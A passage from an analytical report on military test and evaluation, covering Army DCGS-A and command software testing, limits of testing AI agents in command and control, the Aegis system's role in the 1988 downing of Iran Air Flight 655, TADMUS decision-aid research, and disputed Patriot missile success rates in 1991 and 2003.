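The Army then tested Palantir against Raytheon for the next version of DCGS-A, a package for battalions called Capability Drop 1. The first phase, in August 2018, was supposed to measure the performance of both candidates, but the Army's data was inadequate. DOT&E accepted that later events provided enough data to choose a vendor. Users found the software useful and easy to use, but the test units had not trained together enough to fit it into their work. In 2019, the Army chose Palantir to make the initial deliveries, under an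 award that could be worth more than $800 million, according to MuckRock's *Army names Silicon Valley’s data mining company Palantir to lead battlefield intelligence*.

Palantir also won Capability Drop 2, a cloud database meant to draw on hundreds of intelligence sources. Most of its tests were scaled back. The Army built a "test harness" to generate data and process the results, but it did not work. A field test due in June 2021 became a laboratory test that the programme office ran itself with a small data set. Twice in 2022 DOT&E refused to approve plans for an operational test, and each time the Army went ahead with what it called a customer test, run for the programme office.

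In its report for 2022, DOT&E, the Pentagon's chief tester, explained why it had rejected the Army's test plan. The Army planned to rely on observers' notes, surveys, interviews and screenshots, which DOT&E found were not adequate "to determine the accuracy or completeness" of the software's picture of the battlefield. The 2012 survey had the same weakness.

In the customer tests, users could not bring in enough data from the required sources to do their intelligence missions, although the Army was adding more feeds. In its report for 2023, DOT&E wrote that the analytic tools might work effectively if the database were adequate. The Army seems to have been partly at fault, because it lacked the organisation and training to manage so much data. Capability Drop 2 therefore neither passed nor failed, but by then the Army had already made it available to soldiers without formally fielding it.

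| Version of DCGS-A | Main test | Independent finding |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline 1.0 | Brigade in the field, 2012 | Tested and found wanting on all three counts |
| Release 2 | Brigade in the field, 2015 | Tested and found effective, but not survivable |
| Capability Drop 1 | Two vendors, 2018 | Enough evidence to choose a vendor and start fielding |
| Capability Drop 2 | Customer tests, 2022 | No adequate operational test |

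DOT&E can publish whether a system passed its test while keeping the details classified. Its full report on the 2012 test of DCGS-A was secret, and its 2016 report has a classified annex, but anyone could read whether the system had passed. Without a published verdict, an outsider cannot tell whether a tool is untested or its results are classified. The figures for Maven come mostly from exercises and cannot replace such a verdict.

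### A security memo and a smaller test office

The Army's newer command software has also had security problems. Next Generation Command and Control is a programme to put a division's maps, messages and data on one system, and Anduril leads a team that includes Palantir on the main prototype. An internal Army memo from September 2025, reported by Reuters the following month, rated the prototype "very high risk". According to the memo, the Army could not control who saw what, monitor what users were doing or confirm that the software was secure. Any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, whatever their clearance. One third-party application had 25 serious flaws, and the Army had not finished assessing others.

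The Army's chief information officer replied that the memo was part of a process that helped the service find and reduce such weaknesses. Anduril called it an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. These replies are compatible with the memo, because the prototype could have had fewer faults by October than in September, and the faults could have been in the applications rather than the platform. But DCGS-A failed on survivability in both 2012 and 2015, the second time because of the networks around it, so a vendor's assurance about its own component does not establish that the whole system is secure. The memo was a security review of an early version and contains no evidence on whether a division commands better with the software. In June 2026 Palantir praised the programme for shortening "the path from experimentation to fielded capability",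 which is a claim about how fast the Army can buy software. Security reviews are one of the things that slow that process.

Fewer people now check such claims. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 staff to 46. He said a review had found that the office did redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery, and he expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year. Sen. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut reckless and warned that it might leave the office unable to oversee critical programmes properly.

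The history of DCGS-A supports arguments both for and against halving DOT&E's staff. DOT&E had to read the plans for Capability Drop 2 closely to see that surveys and screenshots could not show whether the software was accurate, and an office half the size will read fewer plans, or read them less closely. But even the larger office could not make the Army fix the problem it had identified. DOT&E had been urging the Army since 2014 to buy automated tools for collecting test data. Nine years later the Army still had none, and soldiers were using software that nobody had properly tested.

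Those missing tools matter more for AI. To meet the Pentagon's 2024 manual on AI-enabled systems, testers of intelligence software have to know exactly what went into the database to judge whether the output is right. DOT&E had already asked the Army in 2023 for a way to measure advanced data systems, including those that use machine learning.

### Why a result for an AI agent may not last

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose AI agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing methods can support such a promise. They reviewed 240 test practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British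 and NATO, identified eight assumptions the practices rely on about the system being tested, and argue that agents weaken all of them.

Their main concern is using a test result to support a claim about the system in use. A tester may have a clear claim and good data but no sound reason to think that the fielded system will behave as the tested one did. DCGS-A had this problem in 2012, when its software worked in the laboratory but the argument that it would therefore work in the field failed because of a fence. That case involved no AI agents, which add new ways for such an argument to fail.

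Memory can change how an AI agent behaves after testing. Richard and colleagues describe a planning agent that keeps its history across sessions, so options it wrote early in a campaign influence later ones. An agent that passed a test in March with an empty memory is in a sense a different system by June, even if its code has not changed. Its connections may also have grown, because agents choose their own sources and tools, and can query databases or call on other agents added after testing ended. The version in the test report may then no longer exist.

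Errors are harder to bound across a chain of steps than in a single answer. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and one wrong step spoils the result, it will complete a 10-step task 90 percent of the time and a 50-step task only 61 percent of the time. These figures are invented, and a good agent will correct some of its mistakes, so the real decline may be much gentler. A tester who measured only single steps could not tell how steep it is.

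Testing each agent alone would also miss problems that arise only when agents are combined. In another of the review's scenarios, national systems in a coalition send summaries in ordinary language to an agent that merges them. Even if each summary is accurate, the merged plan might be unworkable, for instance because two countries have promised the same tanker aircraft.

Human supervision might catch such errors, and most official assurances depend on it. Richard and colleagues argue that supervision becomes less effective because the operator has less time to intervene and understands less of what the system is doing. They do not assess the methods for measuring this decline, which require experiments with human subjects.

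The review is also limited because it relies on the properties of agents and the wording of test documents, and did not test any agents. It acknowledges that classified programmes may already have answers to some of these problems. "Weakened" tests can still be useful. Testers have long dealt with software updates and crews that learn, and a test of last month's version is usually better than no test.

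Richard and colleagues think testers can support narrower claims, provided the methods for them mature. A tester can define a limited mission, such as tracking ships in one sea area from a fixed list of sensors, and make no claim outside it. Testers can also make claims about the agent's whole path to an answer, since an agent that relies on a wrong source can give a correct recommendation once and fail the next time. Developers can build in limits that software enforces while the agent runs, such as a rule that it can never send a strike request itself, and testers can try to break them. Testers can also run the same problem many times and report how much the results vary.

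Even a long series of clean test runs supports only a modest claim. Suppose an agent goes through one scenario 100 times, with its memory cleared before each run, and never recommends a target on the no-strike list. The tester can then say, with 95 percent confidence, that this version with these data sources would recommend such a target in fewer than 3 percent of runs of that scenario. That is a much weaker claim than "safe", and a commander who uses the agent hundreds of times a day might find 3 percent alarming. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 clean runs, which is feasible in simulation but not with a brigade in the field.

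Because agents keep changing after the test, Richard and colleagues propose that approval should expire. A claim might lapse when the agent gains a new data source or after a fixed number of weeks, and a named person would be responsible for any remaining uncertainty. Monitoring in service would supply part of the evidence. Judging by its record with Capability Drop 2, the Army would find this difficult. In a two-week test, it could not establish how much of the data from each source the software had imported accurately, and monitoring an agent would mean answering questions like that every day.

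## The Aegis combat system and the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988

The Army lacked adequate tools for recording what its intelligence software did in tests. The Navy had a much better record of Aegis, the combat system on its newest cruisers, because Aegis saved its radar tracks and computer data on magnetic tape. On 3 July 1988, one of those cruisers, USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew believed a fighter was diving at them, but the tapes showed that the aircraft was climbing and sending only the kind of code that airliners use.

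### What Aegis put in front of the crew

The SPY-1 radar in Aegis could track many aircraft and ships at once. Aegis computers gave each contact a number and recorded its position, course, speed and altitude. They also recorded its reply to an Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) query, a radio signal from the ship that a transponder on the aircraft answers with a code. Only military aircraft answer in Mode II. Airliners answer in Mode III, but military aircraft can too, so a Mode III reply does not prove a plane is harmless.

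The captain and his senior officers watched four large square screens showing a flat map of the area. Each contact appeared as a symbol with a line for its course and speed, and an operator could add a short label. According to the official inquiry's report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988), these screens could not display altitude in real time. An officer had to select the contact and read its altitude on a small display at his own console.

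Aegis was a decision aid because it sorted information from many sensors for people who then decided whether to fire. It followed rules that people had written and did not learn from data, so it was not AI in today's sense. It could not tell an airliner from a fighter, since its radar operators could not judge a contact's size. In his endorsement of the report, Adm. William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that identifying the type of aircraft was "still a matter for human judgment".

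### Tests against drones

The Navy's independent test force began testing Aegis in 1979 at a land site in New Jersey, where it could only simulate missile launches. In 1983 and 1984 it tested the system at sea on the cruiser USS Ticonderoga, with real missiles and target drones. The tests covered how well the ship searched for, detected and tracked the drones, and whether its missiles hit them.

GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) examined these results because the Navy was using them to justify buying a new class of Aegis destroyers. GAO found that crews could predict the general direction, timing and type of each attack. Aircraft laid chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse radar, and then left just before a drone arrived. Notices gave the time of a test to within six to eight hours and named the aircraft that would launch the drones. The shape of the test range let drones approach from only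 one sector, and test officials admitted that it was easy to know where to look.

They replied that such warnings were irrelevant because Aegis could run fully automatically. This is a fair answer for an all-out missile attack on a fleet, when a crew might let the system run by itself. But in the Gulf, captains decided whether to fire, so a test that made the crew's job easy left out much of what mattered.

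GAO also criticised the reporting of results. The test force ran too few trials of any one scenario for reliable statistics, and reported no overall success rate. GAO calculated one, which remains classified, and found that the simulated engagements on land had not predicted the results at sea. Yet DOT&E had told Congress of an "excellent correlation" between the two. DOT&E's account of the 1984 tests also did not make clear that the ship had tracked two low-flying targets with the help of ducting, in which layers of air trap radio waves and carry them unusually far.

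GAO published these criticisms three weeks after the airliner was lost, but it had finished its fieldwork in March, so hindsight does not explain them. GAO never mentions airliners in its public account of the Aegis tests. Its checklist for the physical environment included clutter and IFF, and it found no significant problem in that category. The Navy had tested whether a ship could hit what attacked it, and GAO objected that the tests made this too easy. Neither the published test measures nor GAO's criticisms covered whether a crew would avoid firing on a harmless aircraft.

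### Seven minutes on 3 July

Vincennes had the Navy's highest readiness ratings when it received its orders for the Gulf in April 1988. It had never been in combat, and it left at short notice and missed two exercises that ships bound for the region normally completed.

On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on a helicopter from Vincennes. Vincennes and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, closed on the boats and opened fire at 06:43 GMT. Four minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The flight was 27 minutes late, which made it harder to match with the airline timetable aboard Vincennes. Fogarty's team reconstructed what followed from the tapes and testimony.

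| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles away, Mode III code 6760 | Unknown, assumed enemy |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, same code | A Mode II code, so an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | F-14 approaching; one officer says "possible" airliner |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | F-14 ignoring radio warnings |
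| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Altitude begins to fall, according to reports late in this minute |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet at missile launch | F-14 diving and speeding up |

The mistaken identity probably came from a separate device that sent its own IFF queries. It accepted replies from a band of distances that the operator set by hand, and this band did not move with the aircraft. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it took off and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, while the band still covered the area around Bandar Abbas. A military aircraft on the ground there could have replied, and ducting was strong enough that day to carry its reply to the ship. The supervisor announced Mode II code 1100, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and another crewman then labelled the contact "F-14" on the large screen.

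The main Aegis computers never linked a Mode II code to Flight 655. But the wrong identity was now on a screen that all the senior officers could see, while the correct altitude appeared only on individual consoles.

The false altitude reports came from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer giving updates over the ship's internal voice circuit, who was shouting by the end. The air-defence adviser repeated the reports to the captain without checking his own console display, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. The adviser later said of the men who made the reports, "I had no reason to doubt them."

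Capt. Will Rogers was busy with the gunboats. One of his two guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard to aim the other that books fell off desks. He had planned to fire when the aircraft came within 20 miles, but waited until it was about 10 miles away before firing two missiles. They hit it at 13,500 feet, seven minutes and eight seconds after the radar first detected it.

USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles from Vincennes with less advanced equipment than Aegis, was also tracking the aircraft. Its crew saw the aircraft climb, and two of them recalled identifying it as a regular airline flight. The captain of Sides correctly judged that it was no threat, though his decision was easier because his ship was not in the gunfight and the airliner was not heading for it.

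Vincennes reported after the engagement that the plane had been at 7,800 feet and descending. Crowe at first told the public much the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The tapes contain that altitude, but 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when the wreckage was falling. Several crew members apparently remembered it as the plane's altitude before they fired.

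### "It functioned as designed"

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had performed excellently and that "it functioned as designed". He added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's data alone. When parts of the findings leaked, Time summed them up in the headline *Blaming Men Not Machines*.

This finding is well supported for the sensors. Navy specialists found no anomalies in the tapes, and testimony from Sides confirmed the climb and the Mode III code. The finding is weaker as a defense of the design. Fogarty himself asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF device follow the selected aircraft, and Crowe wanted some way to separate crucial information from the rest. Aegis had met its specification, but the specification did not put altitude on the screen the captain was watching. The Pentagon now judges operational effectiveness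 by the performance of the unit equipped with a system, so the ship's failure would count against Aegis too.

The inquiry was also less independent than an operational test should be. Fogarty was the policy and plans director of US Central Command, which was running the Gulf operation.

### Stress and expectation

The investigators explained the crew's errors mainly in psychological terms. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit. The crew had reason to expect an attack because Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend, and an Iranian patrol aircraft was well placed to guide a strike.

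This would explain why nobody challenged the altitude reports, but the evidence for it is weak. The two specialists arrived after the hearings had ended, and nobody had measured the crew's stress. Fogarty also offered a simpler possibility, that the coordinator read out the distance and his listeners took it for altitude, or that he confused the two himself. As the plane came in from 15 miles to 10, its altitude rose from about 11,000 feet to 13,000. The distance in miles overlapped with the altitude in thousands of feet, but only the distance was falling.

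Later experiments on automation bias showed people following a machine against better evidence. The supervisor who believed the IFF device fits this pattern. The altitude error was closer to the opposite, because the officers trusted their colleagues and did not look at a correct display.

### Rules and command decisions

In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles, killing dozens of American sailors. The Navy then revised its rules to stress that commanders did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Crowe argued that under these rules the errors had probably not changed the outcome, because even without the F-14 label the contact would have been "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. But Gen. George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

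If Crowe was right, a better display would not have saved anyone, and the Navy needed to look at its rules and at the decisions that put the ship in a gunfight beneath an air route. Rogers's behaviour gives Crist's view some support. He let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark because the ship had detected no signals from a fighter's electronics, and he might have waited again if he had known that the plane was climbing. But he had less than a minute left, and an F-14 can attack from 13,000 feet.

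Rogers also made choices that left him with less time and help. According to ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), a page from an oral history project on American diplomacy, the ship was chasing the gunboats in Iranian territorial waters. Rogers had earlier moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him, which left a less experienced man in charge of the consoles. Fogarty found that the adviser's extra duties, including talking on the radio, made it harder for him to assess the contact independently.

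Fogarty judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. Crowe put most of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner take off towards a battle. The ship's crew had broadcast repeated warnings, but had not made clear which aircraft they were addressing, and the airliner's pilot was probably too busy to monitor the civilian distress frequency. Crist censured the air-defence adviser for failing to check his information, but the Secretary of Defense had the censure withdrawn.

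### Could better exercise metrics have revealed the risk?

In ordinary operations, the crews got little practice at recognising airliners that looked suspicious. In the month before the shooting, US ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft by radio, and only two were airliners. A crew that assumed none of the challenged aircraft were airliners would have been right almost 99 percent of the time. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the area in one week, so even a very low error rate could be deadly.

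Vincennes had one relevant exercise, near the Philippines on 9 May 1988, in which its crew had to pick out attacking aircraft from other military planes and normal air traffic. Officers reconstructed the event from the large screens the next day, but Fogarty's report does not record how many contacts the crew identified correctly.

After the disaster, Fogarty proposed that some target drones in missile exercises should fly like airliners, with the right codes, close to simulated enemies. This would have measured what the earlier tests left out, but it would have needed many trials. Suppose that a crew under such pressure would fire on an airliner in one run out of 20. The chance of seeing at least one such mistake in ten runs is

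1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

and it takes 59 runs to raise it to 95 percent. The Navy had already said that it lacked the missiles and drones to test Aegis thoroughly in every scenario, so most of these runs would have had to be simulations.

Counting false reports would have required fewer test runs than waiting for a wrong shot. Observers could have recorded what the crew said about each contact and compared it with the tapes. If a crew makes 30 altitude reports in a run and 5 percent are wrong, and the errors are independent, one run has a 79 percent chance of exposing at least one error. The comparison would also have shown how long a wrong report survived before someone corrected it. The tapes alone would not have been enough, because the Navy could not determine from them what the captain and his adviser had done at their consoles.

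A stressful exercise scored this way would have had a good chance of revealing that captains depended on spoken altitude reports. It would have been less likely to catch the IFF mistake, which apparently required a particular setting, unusual atmospheric conditions and a military transponder at the airport. No exercise could fully reproduce the fear of being hit. Crist proposed adding "measures of human effectiveness" to battle simulations to see how crews coped with overload.

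### Measuring the crews' decisions

Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The Navy also began a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), in response to the Stark and Vincennes incidents. A Naval Ocean Systems Center plan for the first TADMUS experiment included measures of performance and measures of effectiveness.

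Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996) put officers in a laboratory version of a ship's combat information centre and gave them contacts that were hard to classify. In *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, they explain why more data does not always settle such cases. An officer with complete information would weigh about a dozen variables, many of them ambiguous. Aircraft above 20,000 feet are generally not considered a threat and those below 10,000 feet are more suspicious, but many fly in between. Flight 655 spent its last two minutes in that band, so its altitude alone would not have cleared it, but its steady climb was more informative.

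Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison report in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that most of the errors recorded in the first experiments were omissions. Crews failed to take defensive measures or follow the rules of engagement, and sometimes overlooked an important contact. The researchers attributed many of these failures to overload. They also cite a 1993 study in which Barnett, Perrin and Walrath found several biases in naval personnel experienced in air defence, including a tendency to favour evidence that confirmed an existing belief. This finding makes "scenario fulfillment" more plausible, though it cannot establish what happened on Vincennes.

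The team then built a prototype decision aid. One panel plotted a contact's altitude, speed, course and range over time, so that an officer no longer had to remember earlier numbers to see whether an aircraft was climbing. Another set out the evidence for and against the contact being a threat, and the assumptions an officer would have to accept to reach either conclusion. The designers wanted officers to see the reasons for a recommendation as well as the recommended action.

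Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) found in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that the Navy's existing systems did not serve experienced decision makers well in baseline tests set in tense peacekeeping operations near a coast. Hutchins and colleagues report that the prototype aid significantly improved experienced officers' decisions, which were largely not measured in the drone tests. But they give no figures for the improvement, and the people who designed the aid also evaluated it.

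The prototype also had a panel that reminded officers which defensive actions were due as a contact came closer. It might have helped the captain of the Stark, who did not fire at the aircraft that attacked his ship. But it might have pushed the captain of the Vincennes towards firing on Flight 655, even as the altitude plot gave him a reason to wait. To find out which effect was stronger, researchers would have to count how often crews fired on harmless aircraft with and without the aid.

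## The Patriot missile system: claimed success in 1991 and friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

During the 1991 Gulf War, American leaders credited the Patriot missile system with destroying almost every Iraqi missile it engaged. The Army later cut that rate to 59 percent, and outside reviewers thought it could be far lower. In March and April 2003, Patriot batteries in the Iraq war shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. The Navy had been trying to prevent this kind of mistake since the Vincennes disaster. Patriot crews had less say in the decision to fire than the officers of the Vincennes did, because they ran their system largely on automatic.

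### From a radar echo to a launch

A Patriot battery has one radar, a control station and usually eight launchers. Its operators tell the software which kinds of object to intercept, such as aircraft, cruise missiles or ballistic missiles. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the radar first searches its whole field of view. When it detects something that moves like a Scud, the Soviet-designed ballistic missile that Iraq fired in 1991, the computer predicts where the object will be next and examines only that area, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the software confirms that it is a Scud, and the battery fires if the missile is within reach.

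A Patriot crew can launch missiles manually or let the computer launch them. In manual mode, Patriot is a decision aid because it sorts and labels radar tracks and a person decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the crew has in effect decided beforehand by choosing the mode and the kinds of target. Hildreth (1992), in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, a study for Congress, quotes an Army general who said that in 1991 American crews used automatic launch while the Israelis wanted to work manually. A Scud's flight lasted about seven minutes, which is a fair argument for automatic launch.

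### Thirty-three out of thirty-three

Iraq fired about 80 Scuds at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and Patriot batteries engaged about 44 of them. On 30 January 1991 Gen. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded US forces in the war, said Patriot had engaged 33 and destroyed 33. Two weeks later President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, the system's maker, that it had intercepted 41 of 42. In March the Army told Congress that the figure was 45 of 47.

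These counts came partly from Patriot's own computer, which recorded a "probable kill" when an interceptor exploded near where the computer expected the target to be. The Army's chief engineer for Patriot told GAO that the system would record a probable kill even if the fuse went off at up to six times the required distance, with little or no chance of a kill. An Israeli defence analyst testified that on Patriot's first day of operation in Israel, batteries reported hits on missiles that flew on and exploded on the ground. His testimony appears in the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*, which attributes the early errors to the "probable kill" indicators, the confusion of war and poor searches for damage in Saudi Arabia.

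The word "intercepted" also covered some failures. On 26 January a US briefer in Riyadh said that Patriots had intercepted all nine of the previous night's Scuds, then added that one warhead had survived, fallen on the city and exploded. It killed one civilian and injured about 23.

### How the definition changed the rate

After the war, the Army sorted engagements into three categories. A warhead kill meant that Patriot had destroyed the warhead or turned it into a dud. A mission kill meant that Patriot had diverted the Scud and the defended area had suffered no significant damage. An engagement that ended in a large, damaging explosion on the ground counted as no kill. Israel was stricter and counted any explosion on the ground as a failure.

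| Date | Success rate | What counted as success | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | 100 percent | Scud reported destroyed | US commander |
| March 1991 | 96 percent | Scud intercepted | Army |
| May 1991 to February 1992 | About 70 percent | Warhead destroyed, disabled or diverted | Army |
| April 1992 | 59 percent | The same, after a new review | Army |
| April 1992 | 52 percent | Warhead destroyed | Army |
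| April 1992 | 25 percent | Warhead destroyed, with high confidence | Army |
| September 1992 | 9 percent | Warhead destroyed, with strong evidence | GAO |

The claimed 59 percent success rate combines about 70 percent in Saudi Arabia with 40 percent in Israel. Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* reports that the Army had just lowered those two rates from more than 80 and 50 percent when it announced them at a hearing.

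Success rates were highest when a Patriot only had to reach the Scud to count as successful. Once the Army was scoring outcomes, the exact definition of success mattered less than the standard of proof. Excluding mission kills lowers the April 1992 rate from 59 to 52 percent, or by about three Scuds. Then requiring strong evidence lowers it from 52 to 9 percent, or by about 19 Scuds.

Even the few claimed diversions are doubtful. Patriot's warhead threw 50-gram pellets. If one of them struck a 300-kilogram Scud warhead head-on at about 3.5 kilometres per second, it would change the warhead's speed by

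0.05 × 3,500 ÷ 300 ≈ 0.6 metres per second

when the warhead was travelling at about 2,000. A panel of physicists, Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, concluded that a few pellets could divert a warhead only by changing how it flew through the air, or with help from the blast. Patriot also had trouble predicting where a Scud would have landed, so a "diverted" Scud may simply have been heading somewhere else.

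### What GAO found in the Army's files

In April 1992 GAO's director for Army issues told Congress that the evidence did not support the 70 percent claim. Davis (1992) explained in *Operation Desert Storm* that the claim rested on two main documents. One was a spreadsheet that an Army office had compiled from telephone calls to units in the Gulf and staff offices at home. In several cases Patriot operators had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The officer responsible for the spreadsheet said he had never meant it as an analysis of Patriot's performance.

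The other document was a draft report on craters and debris that covered only about a third of the Saudi engagements. One engineer had done the fieldwork in 24 days, often reaching sites after people had filled in the craters and taken away the wreckage. The draft assumed that Patriot had destroyed a warhead unless someone found damage from it, although some units had not looked for damage. One photograph of a "disabled warhead" showed a fuel tank.

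The assessment also left out how many missiles were fired for each success. The House Committee on Government Operations found that crews had fired at least 45 percent of the war's 158 Patriots at debris or false targets. It also found that staff from Raytheon, the vendor, had helped the small Army team that produced the published success rate, and that the Army had paid the company $520,000 for analysis.

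The Army withdrew its first assessment and produced a better one, in which it rated its confidence in each result. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (September 1992) reported strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9 percent of engagements, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it. Another 16 percent had weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close. The 9 percent is not an estimate of how often Patriot worked, and GAO concluded that nobody could establish the true rate.

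Maj. Gen. Jay Garner told Congress that a war is not a test range and that the Army had collected the best data it could. This is only partly convincing, because portable recorders were available. US commanders left them off because they feared that the devices might shut Patriot down, but Israeli commanders used recorders on some of their own batteries.

### What the television cameras recorded

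Theodore Postol and George Lewis of MIT used news footage as another source of data. In *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993), they report many clear misses and a few hits that failed to destroy the warhead.

Their method uses the fireball from an exploding Patriot as a fixed point. A Scud at 2,000 metres per second moves about 67 metres between frames of a camera that records 30 frames a second. Patriot had to explode within about 5 to 10 metres to be likely to destroy it. If the fireball covers the Scud when it first appears, they count a possible kill. Otherwise they measure the gap between them in "jumps", the distance the Scud moves from one frame to the next. The explosion could have happened at any time since the previous frame, so they allow for one jump of error:

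true miss distance ≥ (gap in jumps − 1) × length of one jump

A gap of four jumps means that the Patriot missed by at least 3 × 67 metres, or about 200 metres. If the camera views the flight at an angle, the jumps look shorter, which makes the estimate more conservative.

By 1992 Postol had counted 24 clear misses among 31 attempted intercepts on video. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) reports objections from specialists in universities, industry and the Army. They said that test ranges film such events at 120 to 250 frames a second, that a single camera cannot show depth, and that the broadcasters may have spliced footage of different engagements together. GAO accepted that the videos could not establish how many Scuds Patriot had hit, but did no technical review of its own.

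Sullivan and colleagues did such a review and found the technical challenges to the video evidence "largely wanting". A slow camera cannot distinguish a miss of 5 metres from one of 30, but it can show a miss of several hundred. They also found an absolute contradiction between the Army's scores and those from the video.

Raytheon's best reply concerns the failures that Postol and Lewis scored on evidence other than clear misses. *Response to Science & Global Security Article "Technical Debate over Patriot Performance"* (Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman, 1999), by two Raytheon engineers and a physicist, sorts 29 filmed events by the strongest evidence for failure. Only four depended on clear misses alone, while 12 depended on a flash on the ground, which a heavy missile could cause on impact without its warhead exploding. The paper adds that Scud debris recovered from two of the clear misses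 had Patriot fragments or holes in it. If so, the video method can mistake a hit for a miss, although a hole in the debris does not prove that Patriot stopped the warhead.

Stein and colleagues still accept eight of the 29 events as failures because of heavy ground damage. Even if Patriot succeeded in all the others, and in every engagement that nobody filmed, its success rate would be 36 out of 44, or 82 percent, which is lower than the wartime claims.

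Israel provides a better check on the Army's figure because Israeli teams searched for damage soon after each attack, mostly in cities. Patriot engaged about 16 Scuds there, so the Army's 40 percent implies about six successes. Moshe Arens, Israel's defence minister during the war, and Dan Shomron, its military chief, later said that at most one had succeeded. Charles Zraket, a former president of the MITRE Corporation, argued that so many Scuds would have caused far more destruction if Patriot had not stopped them. But some Scuds that Patriot did not engage also broke up or failed to explode. The true success rate in Israel was probably much closer to Arens's figure than to the Army's.

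A low intercept rate doesn't prove that Patriot failed in its mission. Schwarzkopf called the Scuds militarily insignificant, and a large part of Patriot's purpose was to reassure people in the cities under attack and help keep Israel out of the war. It may well have done both. A measure of effectiveness would have tracked public morale and Israeli decisions, which depended little on the intercept rate.

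### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery responsible for the area did not fire. The Army calculated its success rates from the Scuds that Patriot engaged, so this Scud, the deadliest of the war for American troops, did not lower those rates.

The battery failed because of its clock. Patriot counted time in tenths of a second, as whole numbers, and converted the count to seconds in order to predict where a Scud would be. One tenth has no exact form in the binary numbers that computers use, and Patriot's computer could store only 24 binary digits. It therefore lost about 0.0000000954 seconds on every tick. In 100 hours the clock ticked 3.6 million times:

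3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

A Scud travels nearly 700 metres in that time, so the radar was looking in the wrong place.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error | Shift in the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 seconds | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres |
| 100 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres |

After about 20 hours of continuous running, the target fell outside the range gate. The Army had designed Patriot to move often and run for only a few hours at each site, so the error would have been harmless. In Saudi Arabia, batteries stayed in place to guard airfields and ports, and this one had been running for more than 100 hours.

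The Army had enough information to prevent the failure. On 11 February it received Israeli recordings that showed the range gate shifting by 20 percent after eight hours. The shift grows steadily, so it would reach 50 percent after about 20 hours, and Patriot would then lose the target. GAO found that Army officials had not done this calculation because they assumed other users did not run the system for eight hours at a time. The officials wrote a software correction, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Until then, crews could have reset the clock by turning the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

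### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

The Army claimed a perfect record again in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, largely agreed. Nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas that Patriot was defending, and it engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success. Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a research group, objected in *Patriot Hype Patriot Reality* (2003) that the Army's own report listed 23 Iraqi launches. Both counts can be right, because Patriot did not have to stop missiles headed for empty desert.

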